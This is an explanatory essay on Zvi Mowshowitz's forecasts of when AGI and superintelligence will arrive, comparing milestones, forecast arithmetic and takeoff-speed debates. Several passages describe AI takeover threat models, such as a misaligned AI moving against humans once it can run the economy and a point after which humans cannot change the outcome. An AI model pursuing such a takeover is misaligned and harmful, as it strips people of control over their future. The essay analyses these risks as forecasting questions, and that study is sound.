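# Zvi Mowshowitz on when AGI will arrive and how fast the transition will be

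## What a forecast of AGI is a forecast of

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who covers artificial intelligence in the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase. He has a degree in mathematics, played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally, and worked for the trading firm Jane Street and in the Las Vegas gambling industry. He considers himself a journalist and usually publishes five posts a week, including one long roundup of AI news. The roundup reached number 165 in April 2026.

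In much of this work, Mowshowitz quotes and replies to what people said about an event, such as a model release or a skeptical newspaper column. His opinions about when artificial general intelligence will arrive are therefore spread across hundreds of posts, many of them mainly about something else. He has not combined them into a single model whose assumptions a reader could inspect, partly by choice. In *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), he wrote that he had put little effort into picking a year because knowing the exact year would be of little use. This makes his statements harder to compare over time, since two that seem to conflict may concern different events.

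### The milestones

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, but forecasts of when it will arrive depend heavily on the exact definition. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast from the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, mentions a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for AGI under one definition and 2116 under another. Their answers also differed greatly depending on whether they were asked for the chance of a milestone by a given year or for the year at which the chance reaches a given level. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, adds that people often weaken the definition. She thinks those who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to have a milder system in mind.

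Superintelligence is AI that is better than people at approximately everything. Mowshowitz (2026) uses almost the same wording in *Quickly, There's No Time*, his survey of the forecasts that shortened that November. The AI Futures Project defines artificial superintelligence more exactly, as AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional.

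The group places several narrower milestones below that bar. An Automated Coder could replace a company's entire coding staff. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also matches the best human researcher's "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions and learning from experiments, and can therefore take over AI research completely. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the same group's forecast of 10 November, gives a plainer test, under which a company has an SAR if it would rather have the AIs and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AIs. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

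Mowshowitz borrows these terms but applies them to superintelligence. He writes of a superintelligence that can fully automate AI research, which he labels "SAR", or even do all digital tasks, which he labels "TED-AI". The AI Futures Project places both before superintelligence, so his remarks about superintelligence in 2027 and the group's own date for it refer to different events.

One forecaster can honestly give several dates, depending on which milestone the question is about. Lifland and colleagues all expect an SAR will likely arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. A forecaster who gives the 35% figure would answer 2027 if asked when AI will take over AI research, but 2028 or later if asked when AI will be able to take over office work. The gap between milestones can be much larger. In December 2025 Eli Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence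 would follow the Automated Coder within three years, which left 40% for a longer wait or no superintelligence at all.

These forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Mowshowitz describes what he would expect "if we do nothing to slow down". If governments or companies paused development, every date would move later, but that wouldn't mean the forecasters had misjudged the technology.

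The date in a forecast can also be ambiguous. In 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *The New York Times* that the chances of AGI "by 2027" now seemed remote. Mowshowitz took this to mean before 2027 begins and accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. A commenter on his post replied that three leading language models all gave the meaning as "by the end of 2027", which is a year later.

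### Time until what?

Mowshowitz lists six events that people may have in mind when they talk about how much time is left.

Most published forecasts, including those for SAR and TED-AI, are about the development of an AI system with particular capabilities, which can happen before its release. In *AI 2027*, the leading company tells the government about its AGI but does not release it right away, so for a while the public has no way of knowing that the milestone has passed.

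AGI's impact on the physical world is a separate event from its arrival and can come years later. The blog Astral Codex Ten presents the standard skeptical argument with a thought experiment. If someone brought the plans for a stealth bomber to ancient Rome, even Romans eager to help would need centuries to develop the coal, oil, steel, aluminum and microchip industries before they could build it. Believers reply that a sufficiently clever AI would find shortcuts, such as robots that build the factories, or engineered microbes. Mowshowitz agrees with the skeptics about AI short of superintelligence. When the investor Jason Calacanis predicted that Amazon would replace all its factory workers and drivers before 2030, Mowshowitz called the claim nonsense for anyone who does not expect superintelligence by then, because technology does not spread that fast.

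Next on his list is the Point of No Return, after which human decisions can no longer, for practical purposes, change the outcome. The item after that is the point when AI has taken over AI research and humans are functionally out of the loop. He does not present the list as a sequence, and these two would more naturally happen in the opposite order. AI taking over research also differs from having an SAR, because a company could own a system able to replace its researchers and still keep them in charge, out of caution or because the law required it.

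The last two events are a takeover that leaves the AIs visibly in command, and the death of every human being. A takeover may lag years behind the capability that makes it possible. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes a scenario that puts the intelligence explosion, the burst of progress in which AI improves AI, around 2027. If the AI is misaligned, it moves against humans in 2030 at the earliest, because it must first automate enough of the economy to survive without them. In this scenario, three years or more separate the first event from the fifth. The Point of No Return would fall somewhere in between, and quite possibly nobody would notice it.

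Death is the only one of the six with a clear boundary. Mowshowitz concedes that recursive self-improvement, AI doing the research that produces better AI, has no exact starting point, and he expects the loss of control to be gradual as well. He still thinks it useful to speak of a point at which each has clearly happened. The Point of No Return is the deadline that matters for people who hope to influence the outcome, but it is among the hardest to observe. In November 2026 he put the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and called passing the Point of No Return that year realistic but unlikely.

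### Median, most likely year and tail

A careful forecaster assigns probabilities to a range of dates for each of these events. The numbers below are an invented example of the probabilities one person might assign, at the start of 2027, to different arrival dates for AGI.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 11% | 15% |
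| 2029 | 14% | 29% |
| 2030 | 12% | 41% |
| 2031 | 10% | 51% |
| 2032–2035 | 20% | 71% |
| 2036–2045 | 15% | 86% |
| Later or never | 14% | 100% |

The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Here it falls in 2031, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. The most likely single year, or mode, is 2029. The forecast has no average date because part of the last 14% of the probability is assigned to "never", which is one reason forecasters quote medians.

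A forecaster who says "2031" might also give AGI a 15% chance, or about one in seven, of arriving by the end of 2028. If AGI did arrive in 2028, the forecaster should not be astonished, and critics would have little reason to call the forecast refuted. Zvi described his own view in much the same terms in September 2025, holding 2031 loosely and claiming no "right to be surprised" by 2028. Another forecaster might also say "2031" but put nearly all the probability between 2030 and 2032, in which case an arrival in 2028 would mean the forecast was badly wrong.

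The median also moves later as years pass without AGI, even if there is no other news. Suppose 2029 ends without AGI and the forecaster has learned nothing else. The 29 points on the first three years are gone, leaving 71. Half of 71 is 35.5, and the running total from 2030 onward, with 5 points for each year from 2032 to 2035, passes that mark in 2034. The median is now three years later than it was. A forecaster whose date keeps moving later may therefore have been wrong, or may only be updating as the arithmetic requires.

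Real forecasts show the same features. Before the AI 2027 team published its scenario in April 2025, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team kept the story in 2027 because that was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Spreads can also be extremely lopsided, with a long tail of late dates. Lifland's personal forecast of December 2025 put the chance at 10% by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085.

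Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes with approval, thinks the median forecast matters less to decisions than people suppose. He argues that moving the median from six years away to fifteen makes little difference to what one should do, but that going from a 20% to a 50% chance that AI fully automates AI research within three years should make a substantial difference. That seems right for anyone preparing for a disaster, since preparations have to be ready in case it comes early. It is less obviously right for someone planning a thirty-year career, for whom the middle of the distribution also matters.

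### The speed of takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. By the classic definition, which Cotra takes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, its speed is the time from AGI to superintelligence. This is separate from the date of AGI. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2028 and a ten-year takeoff has a shorter timeline to AGI than one who expects AGI in 2034 and a six-month takeoff, but the second forecaster expects superintelligence more than three years sooner.

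Cotra suspects that much of today's disagreement about AI risk comes from different views of how quickly AGI will transform the world. Many people who worry little about extinction now expect AGI soon but believe it will transform the real world slowly, if at all. A weak definition of AGI makes the gap between AGI and that transformation look longer than it is, because it dates the arrival of AGI earlier.

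Cotra proposes to measure takeoff by the pace of progress in physical technology. If AI can do all the intellectual work in batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft in 2028, her measure is how many years of progress, at the average pace of the past twenty years, each calendar year would then bring. On the fast view, AI spends some months improving itself while physical technology barely changes, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop needs automated physical production, including chips, as well as automated research, so physical signs appear earlier, but the world still becomes unrecognizable within years. Cotra suspects that most skeptics don't expect either kind of takeoff.

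Her yardstick measures impact, while Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, measured capability. He estimated that AI would go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years, and would become significantly superhuman within another year. As Astral Codex Ten points out, "able" here means clever enough. Actual automation also requires companies to adapt the software to each task, and no AI can do plumbing until someone connects it to a robot body. So capability could rise quickly inside a few data centers while shops and building sites carried on as before. Capability could also stall while existing models went on changing office work for a decade.

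The older dispute over takeoff was between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued for a gradual takeoff, because someone will build a slightly worse version of AGI first, and that version will already transform the economy and military power. His test, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* relates it, is that world output will double over some complete four-year interval, which takes growth of about 19% a year, before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky expects a sudden jump, with little warning in the economic figures. His side's favorite precedent is human evolution, in which a long line of apes differed only modestly from one another before a species appeared that could build nuclear weapons and travel to the moon. Christiano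 gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Even a gradual takeoff could happen quickly and soon. Astral Codex Ten compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, reports that Christiano, while stressing how uncertain the timing is, now considers an AI takeover plausible within six to twelve months.

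## The dates he has given, from 2023 to 2026

In June 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt wrote that he expected "GPT-2030", a language model of the year 2030, to outdo people at tasks such as coding, hacking and mathematics. Mowshowitz's first reaction, in his roundup of 15 June, was that Steinhardt had described a surprisingly slow version of 2027. In the comments he restated this as a prediction that the capabilities Steinhardt expected in 2030 would arrive by 2027, and explained that he was counting mostly on new methods rather than on more data and computing power alone. He gave no year for AGI there.

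He also allowed that AGI could take much longer. In the same roundup he called Mark Zuckerberg's view that AGI is far off "entirely reasonable", and wrote that a lot of his own hope depended on nobody finding a way to build it soon.

His prediction about Steinhardt's model has held up well, at least for software. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt reported in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that AI could often complete very large programming jobs if the results were easy to check.

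At the other extreme in June 2023, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) listed the steps that would all have to happen and multiplied their probabilities. This method easily produces small numbers. Ten steps with a 60% chance each give a total of 0.6%, while ten with an 80% chance each give 11%, so a forecaster who is a little too pessimistic about every step ends up far too pessimistic about the whole. The paper also set a demanding milestone, AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, so a superhuman AGI that cost more than human workers would not count.

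Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest. Mowshowitz also entered it, but his main entries were about alignment and how humanity might survive AGI. He didn't discuss the paper in his roundup of 15 June.

### A loosely held 2031

In September 2025 Mowshowitz wrote that if he had to name a year for AGI, by a typical definition, he would pick 2031. He added that he would have no right to be surprised if it came in 2028 or took a good while longer.

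He was firmer about the limits of a reasonable forecast. He could see treating full AGI in 2026 as effectively impossible. He would not say the same of 2027, but would lay large odds against it, though he didn't say how large. He could see defending a median as early as 2028, or as late as 2040 or beyond for someone who doubts that anything like current methods can get there. He thought it a large mistake to say that AGI almost certainly won't happen within five years, and an equally large one to say that it almost certainly will within fifteen.

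Together, these remarks imply a very wide range of arrival dates for AGI, with almost no probability in 2026, a little in 2027, about half by 2031 and a substantial share after 2040. He was accordingly tolerant of other people's forecasts. When Gary Marcus said that AGI was more like 8 to 15 years away, Mowshowitz took this to mean a median of about 2036 and called it highly reasonable, but objected that so short a wait hardly justified telling readers to relax.

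The drawback of a forecast this wide is that it is hard to refute, since AGI in either 2028 or 2045 would fit it. His view that AGI was very unlikely to arrive in 2026 could be tested soonest, and it looks correct with less than four weeks of the year left.

### Two forecasts from Anthropic

Mowshowitz was more willing to take a firm position when he thought someone else's date was too early. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and almost all of it within twelve. Mowshowitz replied that he expected a lot of progress very soon but would bet against the prediction.

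The six months ended in September. Mowshowitz put the real figures at around 40% of all code and 20 to 25% of the code that went into production. He still graded himself poorly, writing that the bet had been easy and that he had hedged too much when he should have been plainly skeptical. He thought Amodei had mainly misjudged diffusion, the spread of a capability into actual use, and concluded that Anthropic's projections deserved less weight, especially those about diffusion.

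A few months later the prediction looked better. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast on AI, said in early 2026 that AI was writing 90 to 95% of the code at an AI company. Amodei's forecast failed badly if "the code" meant all the world's code, as Mowshowitz assumed, but if it meant code at companies like his own, his date was several months too early. The hedging that Mowshowitz regretted therefore seems more defensible now than in September 2025. The share of code is also a poor measure of how much faster research goes. As 80,000 Hours points out, improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so a company might need all that automated coding just to maintain its old pace.

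Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, made the other forecast at the end of August 2025. He said "powerful AI" was still pretty well on track to be buildable by the end of 2026, with many copies running in 2027. He meant the system described in Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Clark added that there were many reasons it might not happen.

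Mowshowitz disagreed that AI was on track for this. He said he would be very surprised if it happened that fast, and was surprised that Clark had not moved his date after Amodei's earlier projections fell short. But he also wrote that it could not be ruled out, which is hard to reconcile with his remark in the same post that full AGI in 2026 was effectively impossible. The two statements are consistent only if a "buildable" powerful AI can fall short of full AGI, or if he was using "can't happen" loosely.

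Clark's date now looks too early. Even the forecasters who expect the fastest progress put AI that can replace the best AI researchers in 2027, and a system that outdoes Nobel laureates in most fields could presumably do that job too. Clark may not be off by much, however. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, thinks AIs as good as the best humans at AI research are at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. It is also hard for outsiders to check whether such a system is "buildable", because it could be buildable without anyone releasing it or even building it.

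### November 2026

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had before. Many forecasters shortened their timelines sharply in response. Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his because, he wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), "I had already made major ones."

He did not say when he made the major changes, but it was presumably after September 2025, when he was still laying large odds against AGI in 2027. The evidence he says others should have noticed suggests what changed his mind. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration in public, and about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put the speedup at 1.5 times or more in the documentation for its model Claude Opus 5.5. On 18 November he wrote that people should have made many of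 these updates "months ago". He may well have done so himself, but nobody can check a revision without a date or a number. His lack of surprise at METR's estimate is better evidence that he was ahead of others than his claim to have updated early.

Lifland and colleagues, the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, were very surprised. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arriving before 2029 at 50%. They calculated that METR's estimate meant AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of that happening by November 2026 had been less than 4%. They then used several methods to project when the SAR would arrive.

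| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste" in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speedup in software research per point of a combined benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much AI adds to workers' output, by their own reports | Mid-2028 |
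| Keep only those runs of the group's model that show a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them extend recent figures from the same company. The earliest date is the least reliable, since it comes from runs that were very improbable under the model, and the group has not settled why the model was wrong. When the group also required the speedup to have been only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later. Still, four of the five methods put the SAR in 2027, and the fifth falls about half a year outside that year.

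Mowshowitz thinks the group has gone somewhat too far. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody does anything to slow AI down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks it is clearly a mistake to say superintelligence in 2027 has no meaningful chance of happening, but he also worries that some people now treat it as the baseline scenario.

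He is cautious because small errors in the growth rate of an exponential produce large errors in dates. If AI needs five more doublings of some quantity to reach a milestone, it gets there in 15 months when each doubling takes three months, and in 25 months when each takes five. A few months of noisy data aren't enough to distinguish these rates reliably.

### Why 2031 and the 2027 odds cannot be subtracted

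Mowshowitz's two forecasts, taken together, don't imply that he expects AI to take over AI research around 2027 or 2028 and AGI to follow three or four years later, and he has not said so.

The 2031 figure is a rough middle guess for AGI from September 2025, before at least some of the changes he calls major. The November 2026 figure is the chance that a narrower milestone arrives in one particular year, assuming nobody slows development. The AI Futures Project has seen readers confuse such numbers before. One reader asked why the group expected a superhuman coder, a less general system, to arrive after AGI. The group explained that the reader had looked at a table giving the most likely year for AGI but the median year for the coder. For Lifland these were 2028 and 2033, so comparing them directly would wrongly suggest that he expected AGI five years before the coder.

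Subtracting one median date from another can give a misleading gap, even when both medians come from the same person on the same day. Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely. The SAR and AGI come in 2027 and 2028 in the first, 2028 and 2036 in the second, and 2034 and 2035 in the third. The medians are 2028 for the SAR and 2035 for AGI, seven years apart, but the gap is only one year in two of the three futures.

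People disagree about the size of the gap. The writer Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's findings are only about automating AI research. People with long timelines often accept that this may come soon, but argue that AI would then have to gather data in other fields before it could outdo experts there. METR's report has no evidence against this argument. Mowshowitz, by contrast, expects an SAR to lead quickly to AI that is better at everything. If he is right about that, and if he would really be surprised to reach 2029 without something close to an SAR, 2031 is probably too late to be his current median for AGI without a slowdown.

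### Against the field's swings

Other people's forecasts moved earlier in this period, then later. After OpenAI's first reasoning models, many people in AI came to expect AGI very soon, according to 80,000 Hours. In early 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away. In the second half of the year, expectations shifted back. Forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus moved their date for strong AGI from July 2031, at the start of 2025, to November 2033 about a year later. Lifland's median for AGI was 2032 in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025 and 2033 in July.

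Mowshowitz picked 2031 during this second, gloomier phase, in a post arguing that people should not overreact to a few months without dramatic progress. His date was close to the Metaculus forecast from before the mood changed, and about two years earlier than the forecast at the end of that phase. This is only modest evidence that he was steadier than others, because the definitions may differ and he had put little effort into the number. But he did resist a temporary shift toward longer timelines.

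Forecasts began to shorten again early in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. Greenblatt raised his odds that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. Patel's forecast changed more. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but by November he expected it by 2030.

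Mowshowitz's estimates moved in the same direction as theirs. His odds for an SAR in 2027 are now higher than the odds Greenblatt gave in April for full automation, even though Greenblatt's forecast allowed an extra year. Greenblatt may have changed his estimate since. Mowshowitz's odds are lower than the AI Futures Project's, possibly by only a few percentage points.

### Whether the exact year matters

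Mowshowitz agrees with Greenblatt that precise timelines matter little to decisions, but that a big jump in the chance of upheaval within a few years can matter a lot. He compares this to estimates of the chance that AI causes a disaster. He thinks anyone who puts that chance between 10% and 90% should mostly react in the same ways.

A median can hide the most important part of a forecast, such as a sizeable chance of upheaval much sooner. In a conversation described in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, little more than two years away.

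The researcher TsviBT replied "Wrong" to the claim about medians in a comment on Mowshowitz's September 2025 post. Funders had repeatedly told TsviBT that they would not support reprogenetics, the use of reproductive technology to have children with traits such as greater intelligence, because AGI was coming too soon for it to matter. Such children would need about twenty years to grow up. If the chance of AGI within twenty years is 40% rather than 90%, the project's chance of finishing in time is 60% rather than 10%, which makes it six times as good an investment, other things being equal. TsviBT had already argued in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that people should also work on what would save humanity if AGI comes in 20 or 50 years.

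This objection seems right for projects that take decades, whose value depends on the middle and late parts of the forecast. Greenblatt partly allows for this when he says fairly precise views help people choosing between kinds of safety work. He calls that need niche, though it is the main concern for the funders TsviBT describes.

People also disagree about how much the near-term odds matter. Greenblatt thinks a rise from 20% to 50% could be a reason to change strategy. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50% and Erdil puts it at 20%, but they agreed that the difference was not huge and that a serious plan is needed at either number. Both positions can be true, because a government should prepare at 20% but has a much better reason at 50% to drop slower projects and accept expensive emergency measures.

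By Greenblatt's own rule, timelines are worth arguing hard about when there seems to be, for example, more than a 25% chance of very rapid change in under two years. Mowshowitz's estimate for 2027 is well above that, which explains why he wrote a long post about timelines in November 2026 even though he cares little about exact years. His advice there does not depend on whose median is right. He writes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. He adds that he has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027.

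## What he counts as evidence: scaling, reasoning models and trend lines

Until 2024, AI companies improved their language models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the phase in which a model learns patterns from an enormous amount of text. They used more computing power, data and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The returns were roughly logarithmic, meaning that each tenfold increase in computing power improved the models about as much as the last one but cost ten times as much. In a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Gary Marcus warned that this pattern was a hypothesis based on past trends, not a law of nature. Mowshowitz said in 2023 that he was counting mostly on new methods, and one arrived in September 2024.

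### A new way to spend computing power

OpenAI trained o1, the first reasoning model, to work through a problem at length before answering. It did this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Developers could now put computing power into pretraining, reinforcement learning and the thinking behind each answer. In *GPT-o1* (2024), Mowshowitz called this a rather big improvement if returns are logarithmic in all three. After years of growth, another tenfold increase in pretraining is extremely expensive, while the first tenfold increase in a new and still small use of computing power is cheap.

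The model itself impressed him less. He thought o1 had about the same underlying intelligence as its predecessor GPT-4o, with better tools and more time, and that raising that intelligence would take "GPT-5 or similar". After months of hype, o1 fell somewhat short of his median expectation. He called the release "not a major update either way" when explaining why the stock market had barely moved. He also wrote that o1 accelerated the timeline, but he meant compared with a world that didn't yet have such a model. The release therefore seems to have left his own expectations roughly unchanged.

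### The supposed wall

In November 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, was disappointing, especially at coding. It also reported that Google's latest Gemini had fallen short, and that Anthropic had held back Claude Opus 3.5 because the improvement didn't justify the cost. The Information and Reuters published similar reports. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

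Mowshowitz's best guess in *AI #90* (2024) was that both sides were partly right, because pure scaling was hitting a wall but companies were finding other ways to improve their models, starting with o1. He said he was highly uncertain and gave substantial probability to progress getting a lot harder, so the reports probably moved him somewhat toward expecting slower progress. Even then, he expected AI to keep improving quickly for a while.

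The following week, in *AI #91*, Mowshowitz passed on a prediction by Joshua Achiam of OpenAI that AI would improve at many specialized technical tasks most people don't know or care about, creating an illusion that progress had stopped. By December, after a run of releases from OpenAI and Google, he wrote confidently in *AI #94* that capabilities were not hitting a wall.

This quick recovery doesn't contradict his November view, because he was now talking about capabilities as a whole. Much of the improvement came from the extra computing power that reasoning models use. In *o1 Turns Pro*, he conceded that comparing o1 with models that use less computing power was in a sense cheating, but insisted that "progress is progress".

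### o3 and r1

OpenAI announced o3, its next reasoning model, on 20 December 2024. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, the best score rose from 2% to 25%. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu had not expected that score until the end of 2025. On ARC-AGI, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. The test's creator, François Chollet, noted that earlier models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5% (quoted in Willison 2024).

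This was the clearest move toward earlier dates in the series. In *o3, Oh My*, Zvi judged that o3 was almost certainly not AGI but was plausibly at that level in coding, the skill he thought counted most. He thought general AGI was then likely not far behind. A reader objected that even an o3 extended to every subject would be far short of AGI, since it lacked long-term memory, couldn't learn continuously and wasn't built for messy open-world tasks. Two years later, AI can often complete very large programming jobs, but AGI has not followed, so the reader's caution was justified.

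Mowshowitz also warned against extrapolating from the three months between the announcements of o1 and o3. OpenAI had presumably safety-tested o1 before announcing it, but was only starting to test o3, so he put the real gap at four to five months. Part of the gain had come from spending more than $1,000 on some tasks, which a company can't repeat many times. He expected another jump of the same size to take substantially longer unless o3 itself sped up research. GPT-5 arrived about eight months later, and he considered it only an incremental improvement over o3, which fits that expectation.

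In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, an open model that came close to o1 and cost about $2 per million tokens of output (a token is a piece of a word), against $60 for o1. The training method was simple. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and a required format, and put almost no constraints on the reasoning that led to the answer. Mowshowitz accepted an estimate that turning DeepSeek's existing base model into r1 had cost only $2–3 million in computing power. He concluded that anyone with a good base model could now cheaply make a reasoning version of it.

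In *On DeepSeek's r1*, Zvi wrote that the model "shortens timelines". But reading its visible reasoning also made him tentatively doubt that reinforcement learning, the method behind it, would scale very far on computing power alone. To him, r1 seemed to think like a regular person who worked fast and knew a great deal, and he expected to see some sign if the method were about to go well beyond that. The rest of 2025 gave this doubt some support, since companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning without a very large jump in ability. Progress then sped up in 2026, but companies were also changing their methods, so neither year is a clean test of computing power alone.

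### What GPT-5 could refute

GPT-5 disappointed many people when it came out in August 2025. Marcus argued in *The New York Times* that it made basic errors, that it showed "decisively that scaling has lost steam", and that governments should rethink policies based on inflated expectations. Sriram Krishnan, a White House official, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been harmful and was now "effectively proven wrong". Zvi answered both that September with an argument with three premises.

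GPT-5 beat GPT-4 on benchmarks by about as much as GPT-4 beat GPT-3, after a similar interval. Mowshowitz agreed with the AI safety communicator Rob Miles that the launch was overhyped and the model was roughly on trend. Miles added that the trend, if it held, would radically transform the world.

**GPT-5 was not a scaled-up model.** OpenAI had optimized it for efficiency, and its earlier GPT-4.5 was evidently larger, so GPT-5 couldn't show what a larger model would do. Marcus replied that GPT-5 was surely bigger than GPT-4, the model he had compared it with, and that if OpenAI had stopped scaling, that was even more reason to think returns were diminishing. His second point is a good one. Mowshowitz himself granted that increasing model size alone had lost momentum because of its cost, but he thought this had been clear since o1.

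**Frequent releases hid the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.** Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, OpenAI released one major intermediate model, GPT-3.5. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, it released GPT-4o, o1 and o3, among others, and Anthropic and Google released competing models. Users compared GPT-5 with a model a few months old and saw a small improvement. Those who asked only simple questions had little use for a more intelligent model, much as Achiam had predicted.

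If these premises hold, one disappointing launch does not rule out AGI within years. The premise about size is the weakest, because "scaled up" can mean more parameters or more total computing power used in training. Ryan Greenblatt counted GPT-5 among several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. The conclusion can hold without that premise, since a model that is on trend gives little reason to expect the trend to stop. But the argument gives no positive reason to think that the trend leads to AGI.

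Mowshowitz also objected to Marcus's examples of failure. The riddles that GPT-5 got wrong were mostly altered versions of famous ones, written to trick a model into giving the familiar answer. They show that a determined person can make GPT-5 fail, not that it usually does.

He and Marcus were closer on dates than their tone suggested. Marcus gave his range of 8 to 15 years only afterwards, on Twitter, and Mowshowitz thought even that was soon enough to require an aggressive policy response. Mowshowitz also asked two language models what the essay's word "remote" meant for AGI by 2027. He got an estimate of around 2% over the next 16 months, which he took to imply 8 to 25% over five years. A constant rate gives about 7%, so the upper end of his range requires the chance of AGI arriving in a given period to rise steeply over those years.

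Whether Krishnan's claim holds depends on what "imminent" means. Mowshowitz allowed that it was reasonable for the next six months or perhaps a year, and AGI did not arrive in that time. The claim now looks much weaker as a reason to plan for decades without AGI, because several serious forecasters expect AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027. Marcus's range of 2033 to 2040 can't be checked yet.

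### The best objections to his optimism about trends

In a comment on the September post, Thane Ruthenis agreed that AI was progressing rapidly but denied that it was progressing toward AGI. Using o3 for mathematics and Claude Opus 4.1 for coding had made Ruthenis more certain than ever that language models lack the algorithms of a general intelligence. Ruthenis argued that a big enough flowchart could imitate any intelligent agent but would need an impossible amount of computing power, and that a smaller one would imitate badly. Ruthenis also compared the AI industry to Cyc, a project that spent $200 million and 2,000 person-years entering 30 million pieces of knowledge by hand in the hope that general intelligence would emerge. AI companies now similarly pay experts to write down examples of their reasoning.

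Ruthenis still gave about a 20% chance that language models would become a transformative technology or kill everyone without being AGI in this sense. His argument about dates therefore depends on computing power running out before the imitation becomes good enough. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the main missing piece was continual learning, which might not need more scale.

Events since then are evidence against an early stall. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised hardest tier of FrontierMath, where the best score was about 5% in July 2025. High scores can't show whether the models have the algorithms of a general intelligence, because Ruthenis expects a sufficiently large imitation to score well too.

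Greenblatt's objection was narrower. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published by Redwood Research in August 2025, he called very short timelines roughly half as likely as before. He lowered his probability of fully automated AI research from about 25% to 15% by the start of 2029, and from 50% to 45% by the start of 2033. His main evidence was METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task takes a skilled human when a model can complete it with a 50% success rate. The time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run.

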